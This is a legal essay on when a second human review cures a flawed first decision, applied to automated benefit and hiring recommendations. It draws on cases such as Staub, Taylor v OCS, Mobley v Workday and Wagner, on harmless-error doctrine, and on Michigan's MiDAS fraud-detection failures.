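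LCCSA's *Michael Shrimpton v General Council of the Bar* (2005), a short case note for London solicitors, applies similar reasoning to bias. The make-up of a barrister's disciplinary tribunal had created a risk of bias. The original unfairness probably continued unless the appeal tribunal carefully reviewed the evidence and made its own findings of fact. Bias may have affected which witnesses the first panel believed, so an appeal panel that accepts its findings also accepts any effects of that bias.

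### Rehearing or review

A review of an unfair decision can cure it, although these cases might suggest that only a rehearing can. The Court of Appeal made this clear for dismissals at work in *Taylor v OCS Group Ltd* (2006). Until then, many lawyers had taken it as a rule that a rehearing was needed, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal had said something close to that in *Whitbread v Mills* (1988).

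Andrew Taylor, who had been deaf from birth or early childhood, developed databases for a cleaning company. While fixing a colleague's database from his own terminal, he forwarded three of her emails to himself, including one with staff salaries attached. His employer held a disciplinary meeting of 15 to 30 minutes without an interpreter. When the manager dismissed him, Taylor did not understand what had happened.

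His appeal lasted about four hours. An interpreter attended for the first part, and his sister, a teacher of the deaf, interpreted after that. Jenny Sener, a senior employee, questioned him about what he had done and why. She then went through each answer he had written for the original investigation with him, so that he could add anything he had left out. She upheld the dismissal.

An employment tribunal accepted that Sener's review was thorough but held that it could not cure the unfairness of the first meeting because it was a review, not a rehearing. The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal should instead have asked whether the whole process was fair, considering how thorough each stage was and whether the person deciding had an open mind. Even lawyers find it hard to tell a review from a rehearing, so it meant little that Sener had called her hearing a review.

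The court was right to reject the labels, but they reflect a real difference in where the second person starts. Sener said she had agreed to hear the appeal to see whether any new grounds might emerge, and that because Taylor had brought nothing new, she had no choice but to uphold the dismissal. If she assumed the first decision was right unless he could show otherwise, she gave weight to a meeting he could not follow. The notes of her hearing suggest she did more than that, and the Court of Appeal criticised the tribunal for not examining them.

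The Court of Appeal required a new tribunal to decide the case again. Taylor's lawyer wanted the same tribunal to reconsider it, which would have saved the expense of hearing all the evidence twice. The court refused because that tribunal had reached such a clear conclusion that expecting it to reconsider with an open mind was "expecting too much". An agency expects at least as much when it asks an officer to reconsider his own approval.

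The court is less convincing when it says that a tribunal should weigh the procedure together with the reason for the dismissal, so serious misconduct may make some procedural faults tolerable. Taylor admitted forwarding the emails, so there was little danger in treating the misconduct as established. But when a person disputes the facts, the seriousness of the accusation is a reason to take more care over the procedure, because he has more to lose if the accusation is false.

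The employment tribunal had dealt with this point differently. It kept its finding that the dismissal was unfair but cut Taylor's compensation by 70 per cent, for the chance that a fair procedure would have ended the same way, and then by a further 60 per cent for his misconduct. If the second cut applied to what remained, he would have received 12 per cent of the full amount. This approach treats the validity of a decision and its outcome as separate questions, so a court can recognise that the procedure failed without assuming that the failure caused all of the loss.

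### A right to a neutral first decision

American law sometimes requires a fair first hearing even when a good appeal is available. In *Ward v Village of Monroeville* (1972), the mayor of an Ohio village convicted a man of two traffic offences and fined him. The mayor was also responsible for the village's finances, and fines from his court supplied a large part of its income. Ohio offered the man a completely new trial before another court, but the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a neutral judge at the first trial.

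The new trial would have satisfied Lord Wilberforce's description of a rehearing. But the man would have had to pay for a second trial to get the neutral judge he should have had at the first. Many people would pay the fine instead, so a right to a fair appeal would not help them.

The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to accept a flawed first stage. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal in decisions about a person's civil rights. An official who is not independent may make the first decision, as long as a court with "full jurisdiction" can review it. Despite the name, such a court does not always need the power to decide the facts again.

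In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector rejected a landowner's appeal against an order to demolish two buildings. The inspector was not independent, because the minister could take the case away from him at any time. The High Court could correct the inspector's legal errors but could not retry the facts. The European Court of Human Rights found this limited review sufficient, mainly because the inspector had followed a procedure much like a court's and the dispute called for specialist planning judgement.

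The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), which concerned a London woman who had claimed housing benefit late. She said she had a good reason, but she was disbelieved by a board of local councillors whose own council would have had to pay part of the money. The case depended on whether she was telling the truth. The High Court could not hear her evidence and decide that question, so no independent body ever did.

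The distinction between the two cases is sensible, because a court can reasonably defer to an expert about whether a barn suits a landscape, but councillors have no special skill in judging whether a tenant is honest. Most disputes about automated benefit decisions resemble the tenant's because they concern simple facts, such as what somebody earned.

### When a biased report still causes the decision

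A second decision can look entirely fair and still depend on the first person's misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) concerned a hospital technician, Vincent Staub, who served in the Army Reserve. Janice Mulally, his immediate supervisor, resented his absences for training and asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". In January 2004 she gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. The warning required him to report to her or her boss, Michael Korenchuk, when he had no patients.

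In April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without informing a supervisor. Staub later said he had left Korenchuk a voicemail. Buck read Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that Mulally had invented the reason for the warning, but Buck did not ask Mulally about it. She talked to another personnel officer and stood by her decision.

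Although nobody accused Buck of hostility to reservists, a jury awarded Staub $57,640 under a law against penalising people for military service. An appeal court overturned the award because Buck had looked beyond what the two supervisors told her.

Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts from a fire. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intending to bring about a punishment such as dismissal, and the act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of that punishment. Buck's own judgement was also a cause, but an injury can have more than one proximate cause.

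Her inquiry did not automatically protect the hospital either. A biased report may remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was, "apart from the supervisor's recommendation, entirely justified". The employer is not liable if the investigation leads to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report, but it has to prove this. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, feared that an employer could otherwise escape the law by giving the power to dismiss to an official isolated from the supervisors and asking her to first read the personnel file they had written.

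Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that Staub should win, but for a different reason. Under the law, hostility to military service had to be a "motivating factor" in the employer's action, and Alito argued that a motive has to be in the mind of the person who decides. In his view, an employer should be responsible for a biased supervisor only if it has in effect delegated the decision to him. It does so if the official making the decision rubber-stamps the supervisor's recommendation, or learns that his information may be biased and does not investigate. But if she investigates reasonably and finds too little evidence to doubt the information, the decision is her own.

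The majority answered that a witness has no role in running the court, whereas supervisors act for the employer. An official who relies on facts from a biased supervisor has let the supervisor do part of the fact-finding. Alito worried that the majority's rule would punish employers who had tried to obey the law and might discourage them from hiring reservists, but the majority called this speculative.

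If an official had questioned Mulally, checked the rota and found nothing to contradict a false accusation, Alito would clear the employer because the official had done her job. The majority could still hold the employer liable because the false accusation had led to the dismissal. Alito's approach is a fairer way to judge the official's conduct, but it is a poor test of whether she has cured the error, because a reasonable inquiry that misses a false entry leaves the employee no better off than a careless one.

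According to a note by the law firm Proskauer, the ruling made cases easier to prove in regions whose courts had required employees to show that the decision-maker relied blindly on a biased supervisor, but may have made them harder to prove where employees had only needed to show that the supervisor influenced the decision.

### From a biased supervisor to a biased model

Buck's position looks very much like that of an officer who reviews a computer's recommendation. Each is unbiased but relies on false information that a person or a computer put in the file. The legal analogy is weaker, because *Staub* requires a supervisor who intends harm, and software has no intent. The majority even said that if Buck had unknowingly relied on a biased report whose author had not meant to get Staub punished, it would be a considerable stretch to call discrimination a motivating factor. The necessary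 intent could exist if a person deliberately set up a system to reject reservists, but not if a model learned from old hiring data to give them low scores.

*Staub*'s reasoning about causation is easier to transfer. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that a recruiter's final say does not make a biased recommendation harmless if the recommendation causes the rejection. He applies this to disparate impact claims, in which applicants challenge a practice because it excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group, whether or not the employer intended that.

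Chang also cites *Connecticut v Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that people can challenge a discriminatory part of a selection process even if the final result is balanced. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants are equally qualified, and a model rejects 60 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones. Recruiters then hire ten people from each group. The hiring rates are equal, but the model has rejected 20 more Black applicants than white ones. The recruiters' fairness to other people doesn't help the applicants the model rejected, because a second decision can repair the first only for those who receive it.

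An executive order of April 2025 told US federal agencies to give this kind of claim low enforcement priority. But as Chang explains, the order did not change the text of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, and private plaintiffs are still bringing such claims.

### Workday and the employer's decision

The most important of these cases is *Mobley v Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

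In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to continue. Title VII covers an employer's agents, and she thought Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. The law firm Seyfarth quotes her as saying that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everybody over forty, she said, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent.

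In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in work history to screen out people with disabilities. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure.

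The plaintiffs asked in September to represent much larger groups of applicants. They argue that Workday applied common screening logic across employers, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age group. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that the judge is due to hold a hearing on the larger groups in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate or whether Workday was the employers' agent.

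Workday's main defence is that employers make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that customers keep "full control" of hiring and that human oversight is at the core of its tools. The company also says that its software considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products for bias.

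Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, objects that recruiters see a recommendation but not the reasoning behind it, and that the record shows that they approved it, but not whether they could practically have done anything else. Chang, who favours holding vendors liable, would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations, even though they are formally free to disagree. But a low override rate alone would not prove that recruiters were rubber-stamping.

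Workday's argument against a group lawsuit is stronger. It says that each customer chooses whether to use the three disputed features and how to configure them, and that most never used the one that compares applicants' skills with a job's requirements. One employer's recruiters might read every application while another's read only those with high scores. A court could then struggle to decide for millions of people at once whether a human decision had broken the link between a score and a rejection.

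But the defence mostly concerns who should pay. If employers made the decisions, they may be liable for the discrimination themselves. If a recruiter rejected an applicant because of a biased score, the applicant has still lost the chance of a job.

### The claimant asks for a second decision

Suppose an officer stopped payments to the claimant whose wages were double-counted, without giving her a chance to respond, and she asks the department to reconsider. These tests matter when the second officer also decides against her. If that officer instead reads her payslips and restores her award, she has little use for the tests, although she may still want compensation. *Staub* is included in the table only as a test of causation, since nobody in this case intended to discriminate.

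| How the second officer upholds the decision | Fair process overall (*Taylor*)? | Justified apart from the match (*Staub*)? | Right outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the two false entries again | No | No | No |
| Hears her and checks carefully, but wrongly concludes that she has two jobs | Possibly | No | No |
| Finds savings of £17,000 and lets her respond | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Finds savings of £17,000 and does not tell her | No | Yes, if the money is hers | Yes, if the money is hers |
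| Finds savings of £14,500 and still stops the whole payment | Possibly | No | No |

The officer who wrongly finds two jobs has done what Alito asked, so on his approach the department would not be to blame. The claimant still has no money, and she needs to appeal to someone who can decide the facts again. In the UK she can appeal to an independent tribunal with that power, which should satisfy the European test as *Tsfayo* applied it. A court that could correct only legal errors would not help her much, because her dispute is about the facts.

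When the officer finds the £17,000, he is the first person to decide anything about her savings, so fairness on that point depends entirely on him. The reasoning in *Leary* suggests that she should be able to appeal against his finding, as she could have appealed against the first one. *Ward* would matter if the department rewarded the first officer for stopping payments. Her lawyer could then argue that a fair reconsideration came too late, although *Ward* concerned a criminal court and would apply only by analogy.

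To repair the first decision, the second officer has to start with what the claimant earned and owned, and set the recommendation aside until he has his own answer. He should get payslips from her and, if they leave any doubt, ask the employer whether the two names belong to one firm. He must tell her what the match found, and tell her about any new reason, such as the savings, before he relies on it. He should give no weight to the first officer's approval, because it rests on the same false £1,800. He needs an independent ground for stopping the whole payment, and the power to restore it if he finds none. He need not verify her rent or date of birth again, since the double counting did not affect them.

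## When do courts treat an earlier error as harmless?

Sometimes, instead of having the claimant's case decided again, the department asks a court to leave the first decision in place because the error made no difference. The court then has to decide whether the result would have been the same without the error.

A judge who calls an error harmless has to predict what someone else would have decided without the error, often from a file that the error affected. A second officer can instead find out what the right decision is by reading the payslips. If the judge is wrong, the claimant loses a benefit she should have kept, and there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

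Courts still need a way to ignore trivial errors. Bagley (2017), in *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*, cites a disability case in which a US appeals court disregarded mistakes about a claimant's age and schooling because they were irrelevant. A new decision would have taken time without changing the result.

### Outcome and process

American appeal courts once had a reputation for overturning judgments on technicalities. In 1919 Congress told them to disregard errors that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights". It put a similar instruction in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how courts review the decisions of federal agencies. Section 706 requires courts to set aside unlawful decisions but adds that "due account shall be taken of the rule of prejudicial error". An error is prejudicial if it harms the person who complains about it. The Act does not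 include a test for prejudice, and *The Not-So Harmless Error Rule* (Jurrens, 2021) finds that courts have used different ones.

Courts applying an outcome-based test ask whether the agency would have reached the same decision without the error. Courts applying a process-based test, which Jurrens calls record-based, ask whether the error kept evidence or arguments from reaching the agency. In *Gerber v Norton* (2002), the US Fish and Wildlife Service permitted a property development on land where an endangered species lived. Its notice inviting public comments left out a map, which it supplied so late that a conservation group had too little time to comment. The court held that the error was prejudicial. Jurrens thinks the group would probably have lost under an outcome-based test, because it could hardly prove that its comments would have changed the decision.

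The choice of test matters to a claimant who never received a letter about a data match. Under the outcome-based test, she has to show that her reply could have saved her benefit, while the process-based test requires only that she had something relevant to say, such as that the two employers were one firm. Smith (2010) proposes a different test in *Taking “Due Account” of the APA’s Prejudicial Error Rule*, which asks whether the error limited what this challenger could contribute, whatever other people told the agency. For a benefit claimant, this would usually give the same result as the process-based test, since nobody else is likely to speak for her.

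Courts also differ on how likely it must be that an error changed the result. Jurrens quotes one appeal court that treated wrongly admitted evidence as prejudicial only if one could reasonably conclude that it had changed the result. Another court required only a possibility of a different result. If a judge thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the agency would have decided for the claimant without the error, the claimant would probably lose under the first test but win under the second.

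### Who has to prove harm?

In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the person challenging an agency's decision normally has to show that the agency's error caused harm. The Department of Veterans Affairs had not properly told claimants which evidence they had to supply and which it would find for them. An appeals court had presumed that such failures were harmful unless the department proved otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption and said judges should examine each case.

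*Sanders* rejected the presumption of harm partly because it could have forced the department to prove what a veteran had known, or that no helpful evidence existed. With an automated decision, the agency usually has the better evidence. It holds the model, the data and the record of what the officer saw, while the claimant may not know that a match took place. The same concern about proof would favour making the agency show that the error was harmless. *Sanders* leaves some room for this because it rejects rigid rules.

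Criminal courts are stricter. If a trial violated the defendant's constitutional rights, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless. For some errors, called structural errors, courts overturn the conviction however strong the evidence was. Examples are a biased judge or the denial of a lawyer. A court can leave out one piece of improper evidence and weigh the rest, but a biased judge may have affected the whole trial, so the court has nothing reliable left to weigh.

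Justice Opperman reasoned similarly in the South African case, writing that a machine's judgment would violate the parents' rights even if correct. A court that applied this reasoning to benefits would overturn any decision that no officer had really made, without first asking whether the claimant qualified.

### The reasons the agency gave

Even when an American court is fairly sure of the result, it can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. In *SEC v Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved a company's merger plan on condition that its managers give up shares they had acquired while the Commission was considering the plan. The Supreme Court rejected the Commission's reason for the condition and refused to consider a different one that the Commission offered in court. When an agency's reasons fail, the court normally sets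 the decision aside and sends the case back.

This prevents an agency's lawyers from supplying a reason that no official relied on, but it doesn't guarantee a different result. The Commission imposed the same condition again, this time for its second reason, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it.

*Chenery* is hard to reconcile with section 706, because a court that must send a case back cannot also excuse the error. Bagley found that every federal appeals court nevertheless upholds some badly reasoned decisions when it is confident that the agency would decide the same way again. This happens most often in immigration and disability cases. In one example, a man with degenerative neck disease said he watched television for six to ten hours a day. The administrative judge assumed he could sit for long periods and disbelieved his account of his pain partly for that reason. The appeals court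 accepted that he might have been standing or lying down, but held the error harmless because other evidence also cast doubt on his account.

Disregarding a mistake about whether a man sits all day is less convincing than disregarding a wrong age, because credibility is an overall impression. A judge who wrongly thinks he sits all day may read the rest of his evidence more sceptically, and an officer who has just seen a false figure of £1,800 may read a claimant's explanation in the same way.

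The Supreme Court addressed the conflict in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) but did not resolve it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to authorise two companies' flavoured e-cigarettes. It had said it would consider manufacturers' plans for keeping the products away from minors, but it decided these applications without doing so. The FDA argued that this made no difference, because when it did examine some of the plans it had received, it found them all inadequate.

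The Court held that the lower court had rejected this argument too readily, and told it to reconsider. A judge may not need to send a case back if only one of an agency's many factual findings is wrong. But The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) explains that the Court did not attempt a "complete answer". It adds that proof that the agency would have reached the same result does not necessarily make an error harmless. The Court also pointed out that the FDA had cited no case in which the Court had excused a misunderstanding of the law because of a later decision. In Notice & Comment's *A Small Step to a Better APA*, Bagley finds this puzzling, because the FDA had broken its own promise, not misread a law.

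### A decision that nobody can reconstruct

An error is especially hard to excuse when the official was free to decide either way. In the Federal Circuit's *Wagner v. United States* (2004), the Army relied on wrong data about an officer's length of service. Donald Wagner was an Army Reserve officer whom a court martial had convicted of making a false official statement. In July 1996 the Army told him that a board would consider releasing him from active duty. Army rules required the Secretary of the Army to approve the proceedings in advance if Wagner would have at least 18 years' service by his release date. His record was 53 days short, so the Army used the procedure for officers with less service.

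Wagner got the record corrected, and in November the personnel office confirmed that he had reached 18 years. But the office did not tell the person handling his case, and in December the board recommended his release. When the Army discovered the mistake, it asked an Acting Assistant Secretary to approve the release after the fact, and the official did so in January 1998.

A lower court called this approval "strong evidence" that the Secretary would have allowed the proceedings in the first place. The Federal Circuit disagreed. The Secretary had complete discretion and might have chosen to keep Wagner, perhaps because the Army needed officers. Since no legal standard governed that choice, a judge could not determine what the Secretary would have decided. The court held that the Army had not lawfully released Wagner.

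The late approval was weak evidence for another reason. In 1996 the Secretary would have been deciding whether to start proceedings against an officer with a long career. By 1998 a board had already recommended the officer's release, so agreeing was the easiest course.

Judge Dyk, dissenting, compared the Secretary's approval to a grand jury's decision to charge a suspect. If a trial jury later convicts, courts treat most errors before the grand jury as harmless. The majority replied that both juries consider whether the defendant is guilty, so a conviction is good evidence that the charge was justified. The board had considered Wagner's conduct, while the Secretary could have considered anything that mattered to the Army.

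The court accepted that judges can still consider whether an error was harmless where rules or set factors limit an official's choice. An officer who applies the £16,000 savings limit has no choice, so a judge who knows a claimant's savings can predict the result. A recruiter choosing between qualified applicants is much more like the Secretary.

### The "highly likely" test

English law explicitly requires judges to make this kind of prediction. Before 2015, a court would generally refuse a remedy on this ground only if the decision would inevitably have been the same. Parliament then added section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. In a judicial review, the High Court must now refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been "substantially different" without the public body's unlawful conduct. It may still grant one for reasons of exceptional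 public interest.

The judge with the 20 per cent doubt would have found for the claimant under the old test. Under the new test the case is difficult, because it is unclear whether an 80 per cent chance of the same result counts as "highly likely". Unlike *Chenery*, section 31(2A) does not confine the court to the reasons the public body gave at the time. A department can therefore more easily rely on facts that its officer never considered, though English judges are generally wary of reasons that officials produce only after a claim begins.

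A Universal Credit claimant would normally appeal to a tribunal, which decides the facts afresh and so does not need to guess whether an earlier error changed the outcome. The "highly likely" test would matter if she asked the High Court to rule on the matching method itself. If it was highly likely that the method had made no difference to her own award, the judge could refuse her a remedy, even if the method was harming thousands of other people, unless there was an exceptional public interest in granting one.

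### Should courts excuse more errors?

Bagley thinks American courts send too many cases back, and his best evidence is that agencies usually reach the same result again. In one group of cases, an agency had interpreted a law reasonably but wrongly believed that no other interpretation was possible. In *PDK Laboratories v DEA* (2004), for example, the Drug Enforcement Administration had blocked imports of medicines that people were using to make methamphetamine. The court thought the law might allow a narrower reading and sent the case back. The agency considered and rejected that reading, then blocked the imports again. Bagley lists six more such cases, and in all six the agency reached the same result as before. He found a few in which an agency changed its mind, but regards them as unusual.

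He also argues that a harsh remedy can make judges reluctant to find an error. A judge who has to choose between cancelling an important programme and declaring it lawful may overlook a flaw.

Walker (2017), in *Against Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*, worries more that courts will excuse harmful errors than that they will send cases back over harmless ones. His strongest argument is that when a court sends a case back, the agency has to deal with the error and may then correct the same error for people who never go to court, often because they have no lawyer.

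Suppose a faulty match double-counts the wages of 1,000 people, and ten of them sue. Eight of the ten have savings above the limit, so the double counting made no difference to what they should receive. If the court excuses the error in those eight cases, the department loses only two cases and can treat them as isolated mistakes. If the court sends all ten cases back to the department, it has to explain ten times why it counted one job as two. The other 990 people, many of whom may have no savings, will benefit if having to do so persuades the department to fix the match.

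Bagley doubts that officials respond so readily. An overworked adjudicator may pay little attention to the small chance that a court will overturn a decision, and more returned cases would mean more work and perhaps more mistakes. Walker relies partly on his own survey of 128 officials who draft rules, in which nearly nine in ten agreed that they think about later court review. But people who draft rules have more time to think about judges than people who decide hundreds of claims. Robodebt is another reason for doubt, since it continued despite numerous tribunal defeats.

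Bagley is most persuasive about a mistake that affects one case and certainly would not change the agency's decision. An error in a model or a matching rule usually affects more than one case, and for those errors Walker has the better argument. However, a court could refuse a remedy to a claimant with £17,000 in savings and still state clearly in its judgment that the match was unlawful, which would give the other 990 people a ruling to rely on.

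### Rerunning the model

None of these cases concerned a software error. When a model has used a false figure, an agency can correct it, run the model again and see what it would have recommended, which is evidence the Army could never have produced about its Secretary. Researchers studying Allegheny's child welfare hotline did much the same when they recalculated its risk scores with the right inputs.

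The agency has to rerun the version of the model that produced the original output, with the same settings and the other data as they stood that day. A rerun on an updated model shows only what the new version would recommend. Some systems also give different answers to the same input, so the agency would have to run them many times. If such a system recommended stopping a payment in 70 of 100 reruns, there would be roughly a 30 per cent chance that the original recommendation would have been different.

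Rerunning a model with corrected data may show whether an error changed the outcome if the model decides alone, but if a person decides, it shows only what recommendation that person would have received. Suppose a fraud model refers every claim that scores 70 or more to an officer, and a false entry has raised a claimant's score from 72 to 95. Her claim would have been referred anyway, but the officer might have taken her explanation more seriously if he had seen a score of 72, and he can't redo the decision as if he had never seen the 95.

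A reviewer may sincerely believe that he would have refused the claim whatever the automated score, but he cannot reliably judge how much the score influenced him. The FBI examiner in the Mayfield case remained sure of his match, although seeing Mayfield's print had changed how he interpreted the latent fingerprint.

The agency could instead give the corrected file to ten other officers. If all ten refused the claim, the error probably made no difference, although a test this small could easily miss a view that one officer in five would take. The test would also show how officers generally decide, but the claimant's case depended on one officer. The FDA made a comparable argument when it pointed to other marketing plans it had rejected, and the Supreme Court did not decide how much such evidence can prove.

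A record made at the time of the decision is much better evidence than a later explanation. It should include the figures and recommendation on the officer's screen, the documents he opened and the reason he gave. If he noted savings of £17,000 before anybody complained, a judge can see that he had an independent ground. If the log shows only that he clicked "approve" after five seconds, he had no ground except the recommendation, and the judge has to guess what he would have done with a correct one. Human review can therefore make it harder for an agency to prove that an error was harmless, because nobody can rerun the officer's judgement with the correct recommendation.

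### The double-counted wages in court

In the first version of the wages case, the officer approves the match although the claimant earns only £900. The error is plainly harmful because, with the right figure, the system would not have recommended stopping her payments, and the officer had no other reason to stop them. Her payslip should be enough to show harm under any of the tests. Jurrens quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Sanders* that the circumstances will often make the harm clear without further argument.

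In the second version, the officer reads the payslip and overrides the match. If he does so before the payments stop, a court has no decision against her to examine. Correcting the error after they stop does not make it harmless, because she has already gone without the money.

The department's argument is strongest in the third version. The officer finds savings of £17,000, lets her respond, and records the savings as his reason for stopping the benefit. That reason would satisfy *Chenery*, and the savings limit left him no discretion. But without the double counting he might never have asked for her bank statements, and her payments would have continued. Whether the error was harmless therefore depends on what the court assumes would have happened without it. The result changes if the court removes the match altogether, but not if it keeps the officer's inquiry and corrects only the wages.

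The second approach seems better. Bagley quotes the US Attorney General's 1947 manual on the Administrative Procedure Act, which describes harmless errors as those with no substantial bearing on the parties' "ultimate rights". The savings limit meant that the claimant had no right to the benefit. An English court would probably agree, although the claimant could point out that the literal test in section 31(2A) is what would have happened without the unlawful conduct.

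Suppose instead that the officer approved the match without reading it, and the department learned of the £17,000 only after she sued. Under *Chenery*, the department could not defend the decision by pointing to her savings. An American court would normally send the case back unless it was certain of the result, and it could hardly be certain before she had said whose money it was. An English judge might find it highly likely that she would have lost anyway, but would also need to hear her answer first. If the money belongs to her children, the error has cost her a benefit she qualifies for. If she has £14,500 instead, the error is harmful under either country's rules, because savings of that size only reduce the award.

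## What repairs the harm when approval does not?

A claimant who convinces a court that an error was harmful may get her benefit back, but by then she may have lost her home. A correct decision changes only what happens after it. Brandon Mayfield could not get back the 14 days he had spent in custody, and a patient who wins an appeal over rehabilitation may already have lost strength that earlier treatment would have preserved. Money is easier to return than time or health, but people often suffer other losses while they go without it.

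Michigan's unemployment agency caused thousands of people losses of this kind. Attempts to repair those losses show how much work remains after somebody finds the error.

### How MiDAS found fraud

In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect and punish benefit fraud. It was under financial pressure. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might be overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

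In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked. It looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, but it found that anyone who missed the deadline had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional.

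The system then sent a demand for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of up to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then intercepted her tax refunds. If that was not enough, the agency took money from her wages.

The system generated the questionnaire. Staff could carry out any of the other steps up to the fraud finding, but the system could also do them on its own. A claimant could therefore lose her tax refund without anyone looking at her case. This was especially likely if she had found a job and stopped checking her benefit account, because she would miss the questionnaire, and the system treated a missing reply as proof of fraud.

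### Error rates with and without staff

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 per cent in the first 22,427 cases reviewed. The final figures, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are lower and cover people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

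| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have to repay the benefits, but not the penalty. For somebody with Cahoo's bill, that would reduce the amount owed by $28,380.

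The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but their involvement may not have caused the whole difference. The investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the figures, because they leave out any claimants the investigators cleared.

The investigators also repeated some of the system's errors. When staff made fraud findings, they used the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that a missing answer meant fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers the first 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement, describes a second shared error. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks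 when she claimed benefits. This was much the same mistake as Robodebt's, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Another 15 per cent of those reversals happened because the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. Asking the claimant properly the first time might have prevented the error in these roughly 1,000 cases.

A consultant had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations, but under that plan an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The consultant also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because it seemed too harsh on claimants. Under those conditions, examiners would have had good reason to approve the system's recommendations.

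It was not always clear afterwards whether a person had decided a case. An agency witness believed an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another claimant. But the system's log showed "batch", its label for an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### Money taken before the review

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and told him he owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He appealed in time and sent evidence, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund before anybody had considered that evidence. In September it accepted that he had been eligible all along, declared its earlier decisions "null and void" and later returned his money.

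After correcting the outcome, the agency argued that Bauserman could not also sue for damages because the law already gave him other remedies. The court disagreed by four votes to three. He complained that the agency had taken his property without giving him a fair chance to be heard, and the ordinary appeal process offered no adequate remedy for that. Two dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third objected to the majority's new test for awarding damages and would have refused them in this case under an older test. Under either approach, Bauserman would have received his refund but no compensation for the months he went without the money.

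Other people lost much more than the use of their money. Carr describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and people who still fail credit checks. If the agency takes $3,000 from someone who then misses her mortgage payments and loses her house, returning the $3,000 repairs only a small part of the harm.

The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle Bauserman's case, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,700 before any legal costs. The State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) mentions payments for hardship as well as economic loss. The agency had separately promised refunds of more than $20.8 million after its own review.

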